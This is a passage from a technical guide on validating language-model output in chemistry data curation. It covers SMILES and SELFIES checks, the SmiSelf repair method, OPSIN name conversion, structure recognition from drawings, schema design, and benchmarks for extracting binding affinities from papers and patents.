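| `C(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | the first carbon is missing | molecular formula |
| `CC(=O)Oc1ccc(C(=O)O)cc1` | the acid group sits across the ring | InChIKey |

**Parsing** turns the string into a graph of atoms and bonds. It fails on unclosed rings, unmatched brackets and characters the notation doesn't allow. RDKit accepts an empty string as a molecule with no atoms, so a pipeline has to exclude empty strings separately.

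**Valence** is the number of bonds an atom can form. In the second string, the second carbon has single bonds to two carbons and one oxygen and a double bond to another oxygen. That makes five bonds, one more than carbon can form, so RDKit rejects the string. The string's notation is correct, so a program that only matches digits and brackets would accept it. RDKit checks valence in a step called sanitisation, which users can switch off but a curation pipeline should leave on.

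**Aromaticity** is tested using the lower-case letters, which mean that the ring can be drawn with alternating single and double bonds. This works for six carbon atoms but not for five, so the third string fails. The same mistake can go undetected when the model writes the ring in capitals, as PubChem does. `CC(=O)OC1=CC=C=C1C(=O)O` also lacks one ring atom, but RDKit accepts it because every atom has a permitted number of bonds. The ring would be far too strained for an ordinary compound, but these tests don't check stability.

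**Molecular formula** is the first test that needs outside information. Aspirin is C9H8O4, but the fourth string gives C8H6O4. The expected formula has to come from the source document or a database, since the model that wrote the string could repeat its error in the formula.

**InChIKey** comparison tests whether two structures are the same compound. The last string in the table is the para isomer of aspirin, with the acid group opposite the acetoxy group on the ring instead of next to it. It parses, its valences and aromatic ring are valid, and it has the same formula and molecular weight as aspirin. Only the InChIKey comparison shows that it is a different compound, because the first 14 letters of its key differ from those of aspirin's key, BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N.

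**Stereochemistry** is the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. L-alanine, for example, is written `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`, and changing `@` to `@@` gives its mirror image. A protein may bind the two very differently. Both forms have the same formula and the same first block of the InChIKey, so a pipeline has to compare the whole key to tell them apart. The second block begins UHFFFAOYSA when the structure specifies no stereochemistry or isotopes, as with imatinib and with aspirin, which has no mirror-image forms. If a record for a drug sold as a single mirror-image form has that block, the model has probably left out the stereochemistry.

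Following *UnCorrupt SMILES*, researchers usually sort failures of the first three tests into six types: syntax errors, unclosed rings, bracket errors, a second bond between two atoms that already share one, aromaticity errors and valence errors. In *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this scheme to invalid strings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About half had bracket errors and 22% had valence errors. They counted only the first error in each string, so the figures may undercount error types that RDKit reports later.

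### SELFIES, in which every string is a molecule

SELFIES is a notation designed to rule out invalid output. Its decoder reads a string one symbol at a time and tracks how many bonds each atom has left. If a symbol specifies a double bond and only one bond remains, the decoder makes a single bond. A branch or ring symbol is followed by a symbol that the decoder reads as a length, so there are no closing brackets to match. Any sequence of symbols from the SELFIES alphabet therefore decodes to a molecule that obeys the valence rules.

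Language models get considerably fewer structures right with SELFIES, which provides this guarantee, than with SMILES. Tao and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten solved examples and written descriptions of molecules from the ChEBI-20 dataset, and asked for the structures. With SMILES, 89.9% of the answers were valid and 28.0% were exactly right. With SELFIES, all the answers were valid after a program removed any symbols outside the SELFIES alphabet, but only 17.9% were exactly right.

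Their main explanation is that models have seen far more SMILES than SELFIES in training. The notation itself may add to the difficulty. Raja and colleagues write alanine as `[C][C][Branch1][C][N][C][=Branch1][C][=O][O]`, where three of the five `[C]` symbols are carbon atoms and the other two give branch lengths. Of the 16 models they tested, 15 counted atoms less accurately in SELFIES than in any of the eight other formats, and GPT-5.4 Mini got only 40.5% of the counts right.

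A newer OpenAI model did no better at writing SELFIES. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 mini 2,100 times to translate a structure into SELFIES. Almost half of the replies were empty, and another 314 didn't attempt the notation. The standard decoder accepted only 394 of the 753 real attempts, because the model often used symbols that SELFIES doesn't have, such as a lower-case `[c]`. Just 13 structures were correct, all simple chains.

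### How SmiSelf repairs a string

SmiSelf, a repair method from Tao and colleagues, lets the model write SMILES and uses SELFIES only afterwards. Their worked example is a damaged aspirin, `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1=C(=O)O)`, which has an extra bracket at the end and a double bond where the acid group joins the ring.

A tolerant parser first builds a graph, skipping the extra bracket and ignoring the valence error. The program then rewrites this graph as SELFIES and decodes it. When the decoder reaches the faulty double bond, the ring carbon can form only one more bond, so the decoder makes a single bond instead. The resulting molecule, converted back to SMILES, is aspirin.

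In this case the simplest correction was also the right one. But the string with the missing ring digit in the table above doesn't specify where the ring should close. Removing any of several bonds could correct the five-bonded carbon, but only one choice gives aspirin. SmiSelf applies fixed rules to the string without using the compound's name or description.

SmiSelf raised the validity of GPT-4's answers from 89.9% to 100% and exact matches from 28.0% to 28.2%. About 10% of the answers needed repair, and roughly 2% of those repairs produced the right molecule, compared with 31% of the answers that were valid from the start. The repaired molecules were also less similar to the correct ones on average, as measured by Tanimoto similarity, which compares the small groups of neighbouring atoms in two molecules and runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.739 for the originally valid answers and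 0.718 for all answers after repair, which implies about 0.53 for the repaired molecules.

Asking a model to make the repair gave a similar result. GPT-3.5 revised its own answers using the description, with RDKit checking each attempt. The share of valid answers rose from 88.7% to 96.7%, but exact matches rose only from 13.9% to 14.1%.

SmiSelf does much better when many answers are acceptable. Tao and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 a list of acrylates, a family of compounds used to make plastics, and asked for 100 more. Only 23 were valid, and 19 of those were acrylates. After SmiSelf repaired the output, all 100 were valid and 83 were acrylates. This gives a chemist looking for new ideas 64 more usable candidates, but for a curator who needs one particular molecule, any other acrylate is an error.

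### Repair or discard

Skinnider argues that invalid strings are useful because they show which outputs to discard. He trained small language models on molecules from ChEMBL, written as either SMILES or SELFIES. When generating new molecules, the SMILES models produced 90.2% valid strings and the SELFIES models 100%, but the valid molecules from the SMILES models resembled the training set more closely. The SMILES models had also assigned lower probabilities to invalid strings than to valid ones, so discarding the invalid strings removed many of their weakest samples.

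To test whether this was the cause, Skinnider changed the SELFIES decoder so that carbon could have five bonds, and discarded the impossible molecules that resulted. The remaining molecules matched the training set better. Removing the bond limits altogether improved the match further. The limits had distorted the generated set by making the decoder turn faulty strings into valid molecules with too few aromatic rings and too many non-aromatic ones.

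Skinnider agrees with Tao and colleagues that models do better with SMILES than with SELFIES, but they disagree about what to do with the invalid outputs, partly because their purposes differ. Skinnider's models could generate as many molecules as he wanted, so he could discard some without loss. The models also didn't have to reproduce a named compound, so his result applies to curation only by analogy. The GPT-4 figures are closer to the curator's task and support the same conclusion, although the low similarity of the repaired molecules may come partly from the repair itself.

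There is a strong case for discarding strings that fail to parse during curation. A failed parse is a warning about the compound, and repair removes that warning while restoring the right structure only about 2% of the time. Asking the model again until its answer parses has much the same effect. It is safer to keep the raw string, leave the structure field empty and obtain the structure another way, such as from the compound's name. If a team does repair strings, it should note the repair in the record and run the identity test on the repaired structure before anyone uses it.

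The share of valid strings is also a poor basis for choosing a model. Raja and colleagues tested three versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 on writing structures from descriptions. The base model had 71.2% valid strings and 1.6% exact matches. The two reasoning versions had fewer valid strings (32.4% and 35.6%) but more exact matches (4.8% and 5.6%). For GPT-5.4 Mini, 91.6% of strings were valid, but their average similarity to the right molecule was only 0.61. Validity can also be a misleading basis for choosing a notation. DeepSMILES is a variant of SMILES that needs no paired brackets or ring digits. In *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations*, it raised validity from 43.5% to 54.2%, but the valid predictions were no closer to the correct fragment (a similarity of 0.66, against 0.67 for SMILES).

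### From names to structures

Papers and patents often give a compound's systematic name, which describes its structure according to the rules of IUPAC, the international chemistry body. For example, aspirin is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, and its para isomer is 4-acetyloxybenzoic acid. A pipeline can use a model to convert such a name into SMILES.

Runcie and colleagues tested how well models translate chemical names into SMILES as part of a benchmark of 78,045 questions. To reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers, they used molecules added to PubChem between October and December 2025, after GPT-5's release. The main translation set had 9,201 molecules with 10 to 30 non-hydrogen atoms and up to three rings. GPT-5 gave the right SMILES for 43.7% of the names.

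They then asked for the answer in MolJSON, a format of their own that lists every atom with a label and every bond as a pair of labels. With the same names, GPT-5 was right 71.0% of the time. So in at least 27% of cases, the model could work out the molecule from its name but failed to write the SMILES. MolJSON has no ring digits or brackets to match, and the model can choose helpful labels. For one compound, GPT-5 labelled atoms `C_acyl` and `O_me` after the groups they belonged to. A program can then convert the list into SMILES.

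Most of the remaining difficulty lies in the names of molecules with fused rings, which share a bond, as in naphthalene. In another task, GPT-5 had to count the bonds between two atoms of a molecule. It was right for 96.9% of molecules without fused rings and 66.2% of molecules with them when given the name, and for 98.5% of both groups when given MolJSON. Fused rings are common in drugs, so the average accuracy on a mixed set may overstate how well a model handles a particular project.

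Runcie and colleagues ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting without tools, and a newer model or a higher setting may well do better. They excluded salts and all molecules with specified stereochemistry, which MolJSON cannot yet record. MolJSON's advantage may also depend on the task. When Raja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini write molecules from descriptions, the average similarity to the right molecule was 0.30 with MolJSON and 0.61 with SMILES. Runcie and colleagues used a mode that forces the reply to follow the MolJSON format, which might explain part of the difference. A team that wants to use MolJSON should first test it on a few hundred of its own compounds.

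For most systematic names, OPSIN is a better tool than a language model. It is an open-source program that reads chemical names with a fixed grammar and builds the structures they describe. It gives the same answer every time, and it returns no structure when it can't interpret a name, so the failure is visible. Runcie and colleagues used it to score the names that the models wrote. If the source prints a readable systematic name, the pipeline should copy it exactly and let OPSIN convert it. The model then only has to find the name in the document, which a curator can check with a text search.

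OPSIN can't convert names that don't describe a structure, such as "STI571" or "compound 12b". Those structures have to come from a database or the drawing in the paper. OPSIN also reproduces mistakes in the source. If a paper printed aspirin's systematic name with a 4 in place of the 2, OPSIN would return the para isomer. It also can't convert some names in patents, and for those a language model's conversion may be a useful fallback if it is labeled as one.

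OPSIN can also check a SMILES string that the model has already supplied. The pipeline converts the printed name with OPSIN and compares the two InChIKeys, which works even for new compounds that no database contains yet. Agreement is good evidence that the SMILES is correct, because the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. Having the model translate its SMILES back into a name is a weaker check, since GPT-5 did this correctly only 43.5% of the time.

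### From drawings to structures

Many papers show a structure only as a drawing. Besides the affinity questions described earlier, SupraBench tests how well models read these drawings. Ma and colleagues gave four models 1,773 drawings of host and guest molecules, one at a time, and asked for the SMILES string. They scored validity, formula, the first block of the InChIKey and exact match separately. Subtracting each score from the one before gives the share of answers that fail at each check. The figures below are percentages of all answers, from the prompts that included solved examples.

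| Model | Invalid | Wrong formula | Right formula, wrong connections | Right connections, not an exact match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 34.7 | 51.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.8 | 34.4 | 5.2 | 10.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.6 | 27.4 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.2 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 59.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote a valid string for 95.8% of the drawings, but more than a third of those strings described the wrong structure. A pipeline that only checked whether the strings parsed would have accepted 36.5 wrong structures per 100 drawings.

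The formula test helps less as models improve. It would catch 94% of the valid but wrong structures from GPT-5.4 Nano and only 43% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly half of Gemini's valid errors had the right atoms and connections but differed in some other detail, mostly stereochemistry. A team that upgrades its model and keeps its old tests may therefore see fewer failures partly because those tests miss more of the remaining errors.

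Ma and colleagues conclude that the models recover a molecule's scaffold but miss its exact connectivity. For Gemini 3 Flash, stereochemistry seems to be the larger problem, since only 3.0% of its answers in their results had the right formula but the wrong connections. The choice of molecules probably contributes. α-Cyclodextrin, one of the hosts, has 30 stereocentres (atoms whose neighbours can be arranged in two mirror-image ways), far more than most drug-like compounds, and one wrong `@` spoils the match. On the other hand, the test used clean database images of single molecules, whereas journal figures often show several compounds together or one scaffold with a table of interchangeable groups.

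Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help here either. It lowered Gemini 3 Flash's exact matches from 59.3% to 56.7%. The models tested were mostly small or inexpensive, so these figures don't represent the best a current system could do.

### Checking stated functional groups

Models often add a description to a structure, such as "a sulfonamide with a terminal amine". Sulfonamides and amines are functional groups, small arrangements of atoms with characteristic chemistry, and RDKit can search for them. In *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, Cook and Masala (2026) built a checker that extracts the groups a text mentions and searches the molecule for them using 21 patterns written in SMARTS, a query language related to SMILES. It marks each group as verified, hallucinated (the text mentions it but the molecule lacks it) or omitted.

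For aspirin, the checker should confirm an ester and a carboxylic acid and reject a ketone. A ketone has a carbon atom on both sides of its C=O group, and neither C=O group in aspirin does. The patterns have to be specific, because one that matched any C=O group would misidentify every ester as a ketone.

Cook and Masala tested three fairly small models, MolT5, Llama 3.1 8B and TxGemma 9B, on 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds. Their study shows how to check the functional groups a model states, but they don't report how often those were false, so it's unclear how many errors the check would catch. Their acetic acid example shows that fluent text can still be wrong. Llama identified it as formaldehyde in a reply that got a perfect grammar score, and MolT5 called it a ketone.

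To allow for variations in wording, the checker accepts names that differ by up to three letters. But "amine" and "amide" differ by only one letter, and "ether" and "ester" by two, so the checker could confirm a functional group that the molecule doesn't have. A fixed list of accepted synonyms would avoid this.

A pipeline should run this check with RDKit instead of asking the model to recheck its answer. When Raja and colleagues had models identify five functional groups from SMILES, GPT-5.4 Mini reached an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 means no false or missed groups.

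Checking a SMILES string for the functional groups mentioned in the text is most useful for new compounds, when the paper describes a structure in words but gives no name that OPSIN can read. If the text mentions a sulfonamide and the string contains none, one of them is wrong. A match is much weaker evidence, because different molecules can contain the same functional groups. Aspirin and its para isomer do, so both would pass.

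## Extracting records from papers and patents

When a model extracts records from a document, the numbers tend to be more reliable than the details of what was measured. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, gave seven models the same 18 papers on how tightly calcium binds troponin C, a protein that triggers the contraction of heart muscle. They asked for the Kd, its inverse K and five details of each measurement. The models gave the right Kd in 99.8% of cases but correctly identified the troponin preparation, which could range from isolated protein to muscle fibres without their membranes, in only 80.7%. In another breakdown in the paper, accuracy on affinities is 93 to 97%, still well above the figure for preparations.

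As in the earlier 730 nM example, searching the paper for the number does not reveal a mistake about the preparation, so a checker needs to know how the number was assigned to its row.

### Choosing the papers

Smith, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 in *FuncFetch* to collect the reactions of plant enzymes from the literature. Their keyword search for BAHD acyltransferases, a plant enzyme family, also returned articles on bone-anchored hearing devices, which share the abbreviation, so they had GPT-4 judge each paper's relevance from its title and abstract. In a test on 347 abstracts, GPT-4 accepted 154 papers when asked whether a paper "directly tests" an activity and 190 when asked whether it "describes" one. With the wording they chose, GPT-4 found 94% of the relevant papers.

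The search and the filter both lose relevant papers. Of 129 papers in a hand-curated BAHD collection, the wider of two searches found 113, and the filter kept 101 of those. The other 28 would not have reached extraction. Missed papers leave gaps in the dataset, but irrelevant papers can produce false records. Of 65 wrong entries in the BAHD output, 45 described enzymes from other families, and most of those came from papers that cover a whole biosynthetic pathway.

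Many papers that pass such a filter contain nothing to extract, so the prompt should allow the model to return an empty list. Finding papers through a literature database is also safer than asking a model for them. When Romanov and colleagues had research agents search for the papers behind an existing dataset, the agents missed some references and made up others.

### Reading text, tables and figures

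Most binding data are in tables. *BioMiner* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extraction system of the same name and a benchmark, BioVista, with 16,457 activity values from 500 papers. Of these values, 72.5% came from tables, 15.8% from running text and 11.6% from figures.

Software usually converts the PDF into text or page images before the model reads it. If the conversion shifts a column, every value in it is assigned to the neighbouring target. Although each number still appears in the paper, a curator can see the shift by comparing one full row with the page. Merged headings cause similar problems when one cell, such as "Ki (nM)", applies to several columns.

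Character recognition can corrupt exponents in old papers that exist only as images, as it did in two of the 18 troponin papers. If 10⁻⁷ becomes 10⁻¹, the affinity changes by six log units. Searching the converted text won't reveal the error because that text contains the same wrong exponent, so the checker has to look at the page image.

Long supplementary tables lead to omissions. A model may extract the first forty rows and stop, and the resulting records all look fine. A simple way to detect missing records is to compare the number of compounds in the table with the number in the output.

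### Resolving a label such as "6f"

A model can match a compound label in a table to the wrong drawing or name if it drops a letter, reading "6a" as "6", or if the paper also discusses a "compound 6" from an earlier article. Patents may number their examples and compounds separately, so "Example 12" may not be compound 12.

Yan and colleagues tested this step for structures drawn in full in the paper. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted items that are right) and recall (the share of the paper's items that the system finds) into one score with a maximum of 1. BioMiner's own model, a version of Qwen3-VL-32B with extra training, scored 0.813. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.779, Claude Haiku 4.5 0.720 and GPT-4o mini 0.551.

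Matching a compound label to the wrong structure joins a real structure to a real affinity, and each passes every test on its own. Comparing the records from one paper sometimes reveals these errors, for example when one label has two structures or two labels share a structure. An extraction system can also resolve labels in a separate step. In *HARVEST*, Shepard, Musin and colleagues extracted 3.36 million activity records from 164,877 US patents for $0.11 per document. Their pipeline identifies the target, then extracts the activities, then resolves the compound labels. At that scale, an error in 1% of the labels would assign about 34,000 records to the wrong compound.

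### Attaching the value to its target and conditions

One paper can report several values for the same compound, such as one for the normal protein, one for a mutant and one from a cell test. Models tend to return too many of them. GPT-5.5 recovered 99.5% of the troponin results that Romanov and colleagues wanted, but added 2.7 others for each one. Kimi K2.6 added 3.6 and recovered only 89.2%. The additional values came from the articles but weren't the ones requested, so someone would have to filter them out by hand.

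Assay conditions are often reported far from the measured value, in a methods section or an earlier paper cited for the protocol. A model may then fill in a typical pH or temperature. *Assay-Aware BindingDB* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into two steps to reduce this risk. Qwen3.5-27B first reads the page images and copies out the passages, captions and table parts that concern the assay, tagging each with its source. If the paper refers to another article for the protocol, the program searches that article too. A second call to the model receives only these passages and fills in the fields. If the first step misses a passage, the second should leave the field empty, but the model could still fill it from memory.

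They compared the output with expert records for 120 papers, 30 for each of four assay types. They scored separately whether each field should have been filled and, where both records had filled it, whether the model's content was correct. Of the fields the model filled, 0.6% should have been empty for isothermal titration calorimetry, which measures the heat of binding, and 5.8% for radioligand assays, in which the compound displaces a radioactive one. Where both records had content, the model's was correct in 91.3% of fields for surface plasmon resonance, which detects binding on a chip, and in 95.4 to 99.4% for the other three assay types.

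Free-text fields such as the buffer composition scored 100% in all four types, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because the model that graded them was also Qwen3.5-27B. Scoring empty and filled fields separately is still worth copying, because a model that fills every blank can have high overall accuracy, especially if the papers state most of the conditions.

### From names and drawings to structures

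If the paper gives a compound's systematic name, OPSIN can convert it to a structure. *Suitability of large language models for extraction of high-quality chemical reaction dataset* tested this approach in 2024 on 1,000 patent paragraphs that describe how chemists made a compound. A model extracted the names of the product and the starting materials, software converted them to structures, and another program traced each atom of the product back to a starting material. This worked for 929 paragraphs with GPT-3.5, 920 with Gemini 1.0 Pro, 889 with Claude 2.1 and 594 with Llama 2 13B.

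Most failures came from a starting material whose name did not convert to a structure, which left some product atoms without an origin. This happened in 53 paragraphs with GPT-3.5 and 354 with Llama 2 13B. The examples in *Suitability of large language models for extraction of high-quality chemical reaction dataset* include a name with missing brackets, a product named only in the heading, and details given only in an earlier paragraph. In another case, the key to the compound numbers was in an image.

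The atom count catches an omission without reference data, though it would miss a wrong starting material with the right atoms. Binding records have no equivalent check, because attaching an affinity to the wrong structure breaks no rule of chemistry.

In BioVista, 48.7% of the structures come from Markush structures, in which the paper shows a shared scaffold once and lists the variable groups (R1, R2 and so on) in a table. The pipeline has to combine the scaffold and groups for each compound. In BioMiner, the model only matches the variable groups to their labels, and RDKit joins the pieces. Even so, the F1 for this step was 0.698 with BioMiner's own model, 0.561 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.040 with GPT-4o mini. Recall was lowest for scaffolds with three variable groups and for those whose groups appeared partly in text and partly in drawings. Swapping R1 and R2 often gives an isomer, a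 valid but wrong structure with the right formula.

Structure errors can also damage other records. *VERDICT* (2026) extracted data for molecules drawn in 100 articles, once with an older set of structure labels and once with a cleaned set. With the cleaned set, the number of records fell from 3,931 to 3,112, but the number of distinct molecules rose from 1,698 to 2,552. In the older set, invalid identity keys had merged unrelated drawings into shared records. A pipeline that merges rows by InChIKey should therefore leave out every row whose structure failed to convert.

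### What the schema should allow

The schema lists the fields in a record and the rules for what each may contain. Suppose a paper includes this invented table under the heading "Ki (µM)". SRC is another kinase.

| Compound | R | ABL1 | SRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6d | H | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| 6e | Cl | 0.035 | >10 |
| 6f | OCH3 | 0.18 | n.d. |

A footnote explains that "n.d." means "not determined". The methods section gives a temperature but no pH.

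A schema might require a record for every compound-target pair, with numbers for Ki in nanomolar and pH. Software that enforces this schema would block any token that breaks it, so the model couldn't write "n.d." for 6f's Ki against SRC and would have to produce digits. Compound 6d binds SRC about seven times more weakly than ABL1, and the same ratio would give 6f a Ki of about 1,300 nM. That would be a sensible estimate, but recording it as a measurement would be fabrication. The table shows what a strict and a flexible schema would store for the two difficult SRC values.

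| Field | 6e, strict | 6e, flexible | 6f, strict | 6f, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | no field | > | no field | empty |
| Value as printed | no field | 10 | no field | n.d. |
| Unit as printed | no field | µM | no field | µM |
| Ki in nM | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,300 | empty |
| pH | 7.4 | empty | 7.4 | empty |
| Reason for no value | no field | empty | no field | not determined |
| Supporting passage | no field | heading, row 6e, SRC column | no field | row 6f, footnote |

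Under the strict schema, the model fabricated a Ki and two pH values and recorded "greater than 10,000" as an exact measurement. Telling it not to guess would not have helped, because the format left it no way to comply.

An empty field is more useful when it includes a reason. "Not determined" means that the laboratory has no value, so nobody needs to look again. If the reason is "not stated", a curator may need to check the supplement or an earlier paper, and if it is "only in a figure", the page image. A model that is allowed to leave fields blank may do so too often, so a team should measure missed values as well as invented ones.

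The record should keep the printed value and unit beside the converted number. A program can then convert micromolar to nanomolar, and anyone can repeat the conversion. If the model does the conversion and stores only 35 nM for 6e and ABL1, a later reader can't tell whether the paper printed 0.035 µM or the conversion was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

A program has to confirm that the exact words of the supporting passage occur in the document. This check would reject the 1,300 nM value for 6f, because no passage contains it. For a table, the passage should include the column heading, the compound's row and any footnote. A cell containing "0.18" supports very little without its heading and row label, which let a curator quickly see that the value belongs to ABL1 and not SRC.

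### AutoTPD and its audits

*Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these rules in AutoTPD, a dataset on molecular glues and PROTACs. These drugs cause a target protein to be destroyed, rather than blocking it, by bringing it together with the cell's disposal machinery. The main values are the DC50, the concentration that removes half of the target, and Dmax, the largest share removed. Extracting these values poses much the same problem as extracting binding affinities.

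GPT-5 reads each paper in four rounds. It first extracts records from the main text, then quotes the source sentence for each one. In the third round it reads the supplementary files, and in the fourth it returns to the main text for missing chemical names. Programs then convert units, remove duplicates and look up structures. If a compound has no systematic name, the pipeline accepts a PubChem match only when the compound's name is identical to a listed synonym.

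The instructions came partly from an automated process. One model compared extracted records with expert annotations and diagnosed the errors, and another revised the prompt by at most two sentences per round. The revisions could not mention particular compounds or targets. On the seven annotated papers about molecular glues, F1 rose from 0.626 with the starting prompt to 0.980. Under the final prompt, the model must leave a time blank unless the paper gives it for that specific measurement, keep the signs "~", "<" and ">", and link each number to the compound and cell line in its row.

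| | Molecular glues | PROTACs |
|---|---|---|
| Papers annotated by experts | 7 | 15 |
| Records in those papers | 98 | 209 |
| F1 for finding the right records | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| New records judged correct | 92 of 100 | 33 of 40 |
| Missed database records that rely on figures | 93% of 70 | 65% of 20 |

For molecular glues, precision was 0.961 and recall 1.000. These scores are probably optimistic, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the prompt by its performance on the same seven papers. They did not use the PROTAC papers to choose the prompt, and the only change to it was the word "PROTAC". In the released dataset, the model missed 29 of the 209 PROTAC records, a recall of about 86%. Of the missed records, 24 came from one paper, including 21 for five compounds that the model had skipped in a crowded supplementary table.

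The 92 of 100 and 33 of 40 come from a separate audit of records that the existing databases lacked. This is a harder test because it excludes records that a database already confirms. With only 40 PROTAC records in the sample, the true share of correct ones could plausibly be from 68 to 91%, which would mean about 40 to 130 false records among all 420 new PROTAC records. The most common mistake was to enter the degradation at a single dose as Dmax, when the paper gave that percentage but did not call it the maximum.

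Context was again harder to extract than values. In the PROTAC papers, precision was 0.94 for DC50 and 0.93 for Dmax, but 0.62 for the concentration at which Dmax occurred. Recall for the time of the Dmax measurement was 0.65. Some of these errors reflect a strict annotation standard. For the compound SJ6986, the annotators recorded a Dmax after 4 hours but left the DC50 time blank because the paper didn't state it. A model that entered "4" would have made a reasonable inference, but the record would have presented it as a reported time.

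AutoTPD reads only text and tables. Most of the database records it missed rely on figures, such as a curve from which a curator read the value. The same limit affects structures, and 208 of the 960 records have a compound name but no SMILES string. Leaving these fields empty was the right choice, but anyone who uses the dataset to judge how much has been published on a target should know that it is incomplete.

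The scores also depend on how the evaluation treats synonyms. "CRBN" and "cereblon" are the same protein, so Rao and colleagues used a judge model to classify whether differing terms matched, and experts reviewed its decisions. When they ran the judge again, its decisions matched the experts' on only 76.9% of the pairs for molecular glues and 81.6% for PROTACs. Most of its errors were rejections of valid synonyms, but it also accepted "eGFP-SD36" and "eGFP-SD40", which are different constructs. With exact text matching instead, the F1 for molecular glues would have dropped from 0.98 to 0.08 at the strictest level. The experts had also corrected about 5% of their own annotations where the pipeline's output differed and the papers showed it was correct.

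### FuncFetch and data from the model's memory

Smith and colleagues found no invented substrates or products when they checked all the BAHD records by hand. GPT-4 had linked some substrates to the wrong enzymes, but every substrate appeared in the paper. For more widespread enzyme families, they found dozens to hundreds of invented entries. These made up 3 to 7% of the output for peroxidases, cytochrome P450s and oxygenases, compared with 0 to 1% for families found mainly in plants.

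The invented entries were nearly identical to one another and named human, mouse or rat enzymes, although the papers were about plants and never mentioned those species. Smith and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was reproducing its training data. That fits the pattern, since far more has been written about human P450s than about BAHD enzymes.

A filter for species removed most of these entries, because a human enzyme clearly doesn't belong in a plant database. Binding data have no such easy test, because the usual targets are human proteins and a value from the model's training data for a well-known kinase would not stand out. A pipeline can instead require that the target, the compound's label and the value all appear in the document.

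The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 troponin study, the surplus rows contained real data from the articles. That is encouraging, but calcium binding to troponin is a narrow subject, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models rely on memory instead of the text when a paper concerns imatinib.

### Benchmarks for affinity extraction

BioVista scores the parts of a binding record separately. BioMiner reached an F1 of 0.857 for values alone and 0.606 for structures alone. The table gives BioMiner's scores for whole measurements and complete records when it uses different models. A measurement consists of a target, a compound label and a value, and a complete record has the compound's structure instead of its label.

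| Model | Structure with its label | Measurement | Complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMiner's own | 0.528 | 0.626 | 0.323 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.500 | 0.551 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.479 | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.444 | 0.557 | 0.224 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.439 | 0.429 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.445 | 0.390 | 0.157 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.289 | 0.311 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.333 | 0.243 | 0.085 |

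Even the best system got fewer than a third of its complete records right. Two human annotators of the same papers reached an F1 of 0.899 against each other, so unclear papers are not the main cause of the low scores. Splitting the task helped a great deal, as a model that had to write the records from the whole paper in one go scored 0.0004. The general-purpose models in the comparison are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may do considerably better.

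Patents seem easier to extract records from. *BioChemInsight* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 90% for structures, compound labels and activities in 181 patents, which agrees with the BindingDB team's view that US patents are already well structured. However, the 90% figure describes accuracy on the separate tasks, not on whole records.

### Why whole records are less accurate than fields

A record is correct only if every field is correct. If each field is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, 86% of five-field records (0.97⁵) and 74% of ten-field records will be correct. Three tasks at 90% accuracy each, as in the patent study, would give 73%.

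However, errors in different fields may not be independent. With five fields that are each 97% accurate, the share of fully correct records can range from 85%, if no row has more than one error, to 97%, if all the errors fall in the same rows. Only checking complete records can show where a dataset lies in that range.

BioMiner's precision for complete records is close to what independent errors would give. Its precision was 0.606 for measurements and 0.541 for structures with their labels. Multiplying the two gives 0.328, and the actual precision for complete records was 0.319. The comparison is rough because a paper may report several measurements for one structure, but it suggests that measurement extraction and structure extraction mostly fail on different records. Improving measurement extraction alone would raise precision for complete records to at most about 0.54.

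FuncFetch shows a similar but smaller drop. Precision fell from 0.87 for single substrates to 0.81 for reactions, and recall fell from 0.65 to 0.49. A reaction counted as correct only if at least two of the compounds involved were right.

### Repeated runs and human review

Repeating the extraction helps correct errors that vary between runs. Romanov and colleagues ran each of seven models five times per paper. Overall, 76.4% of the fields were right every time, 19.2% changed between right and wrong, and 4.4% were wrong every time. A majority vote can correct many of the fields that changed, but it can't correct those that were wrong every time. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and about 79% in the other four, so a team that tested it only once could have greatly overestimated its accuracy. With majority voting, Kimi K2.6 was right 89.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 96.7% of the time.

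Comparing the output of different models can also help a curator find errors. In the troponin study, nearly all the models differed from the expert dataset at the same few points. At those points, the dataset contained a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and misplaced magnesium concentrations.

People remain important, but they work faster and more accurately when they review software's suggestions. Yan and colleagues had four annotators find the published affinities for compounds in known protein structures. Working entirely by hand, they were right 90.5% of the time and took 196 seconds per entry. When they reviewed BioMiner's ranked suggestions, accuracy rose to 96.25% and the time fell to 35 seconds.

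Whether unreviewed records are good enough depends on their use. Yan and colleagues ran BioMiner on 11,683 papers and used 82,262 of the resulting records to pre-train models that predict affinity. This lowered the prediction error by 3.9%, compared with 1.4% for pre-training on the structures alone. About two-thirds of such records contain an error by the BioVista standard, but averaging over many records can make noisy data useful for training. A chemist who looks up a single compound needs that record to be correct.

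## Checking identifiers and source references

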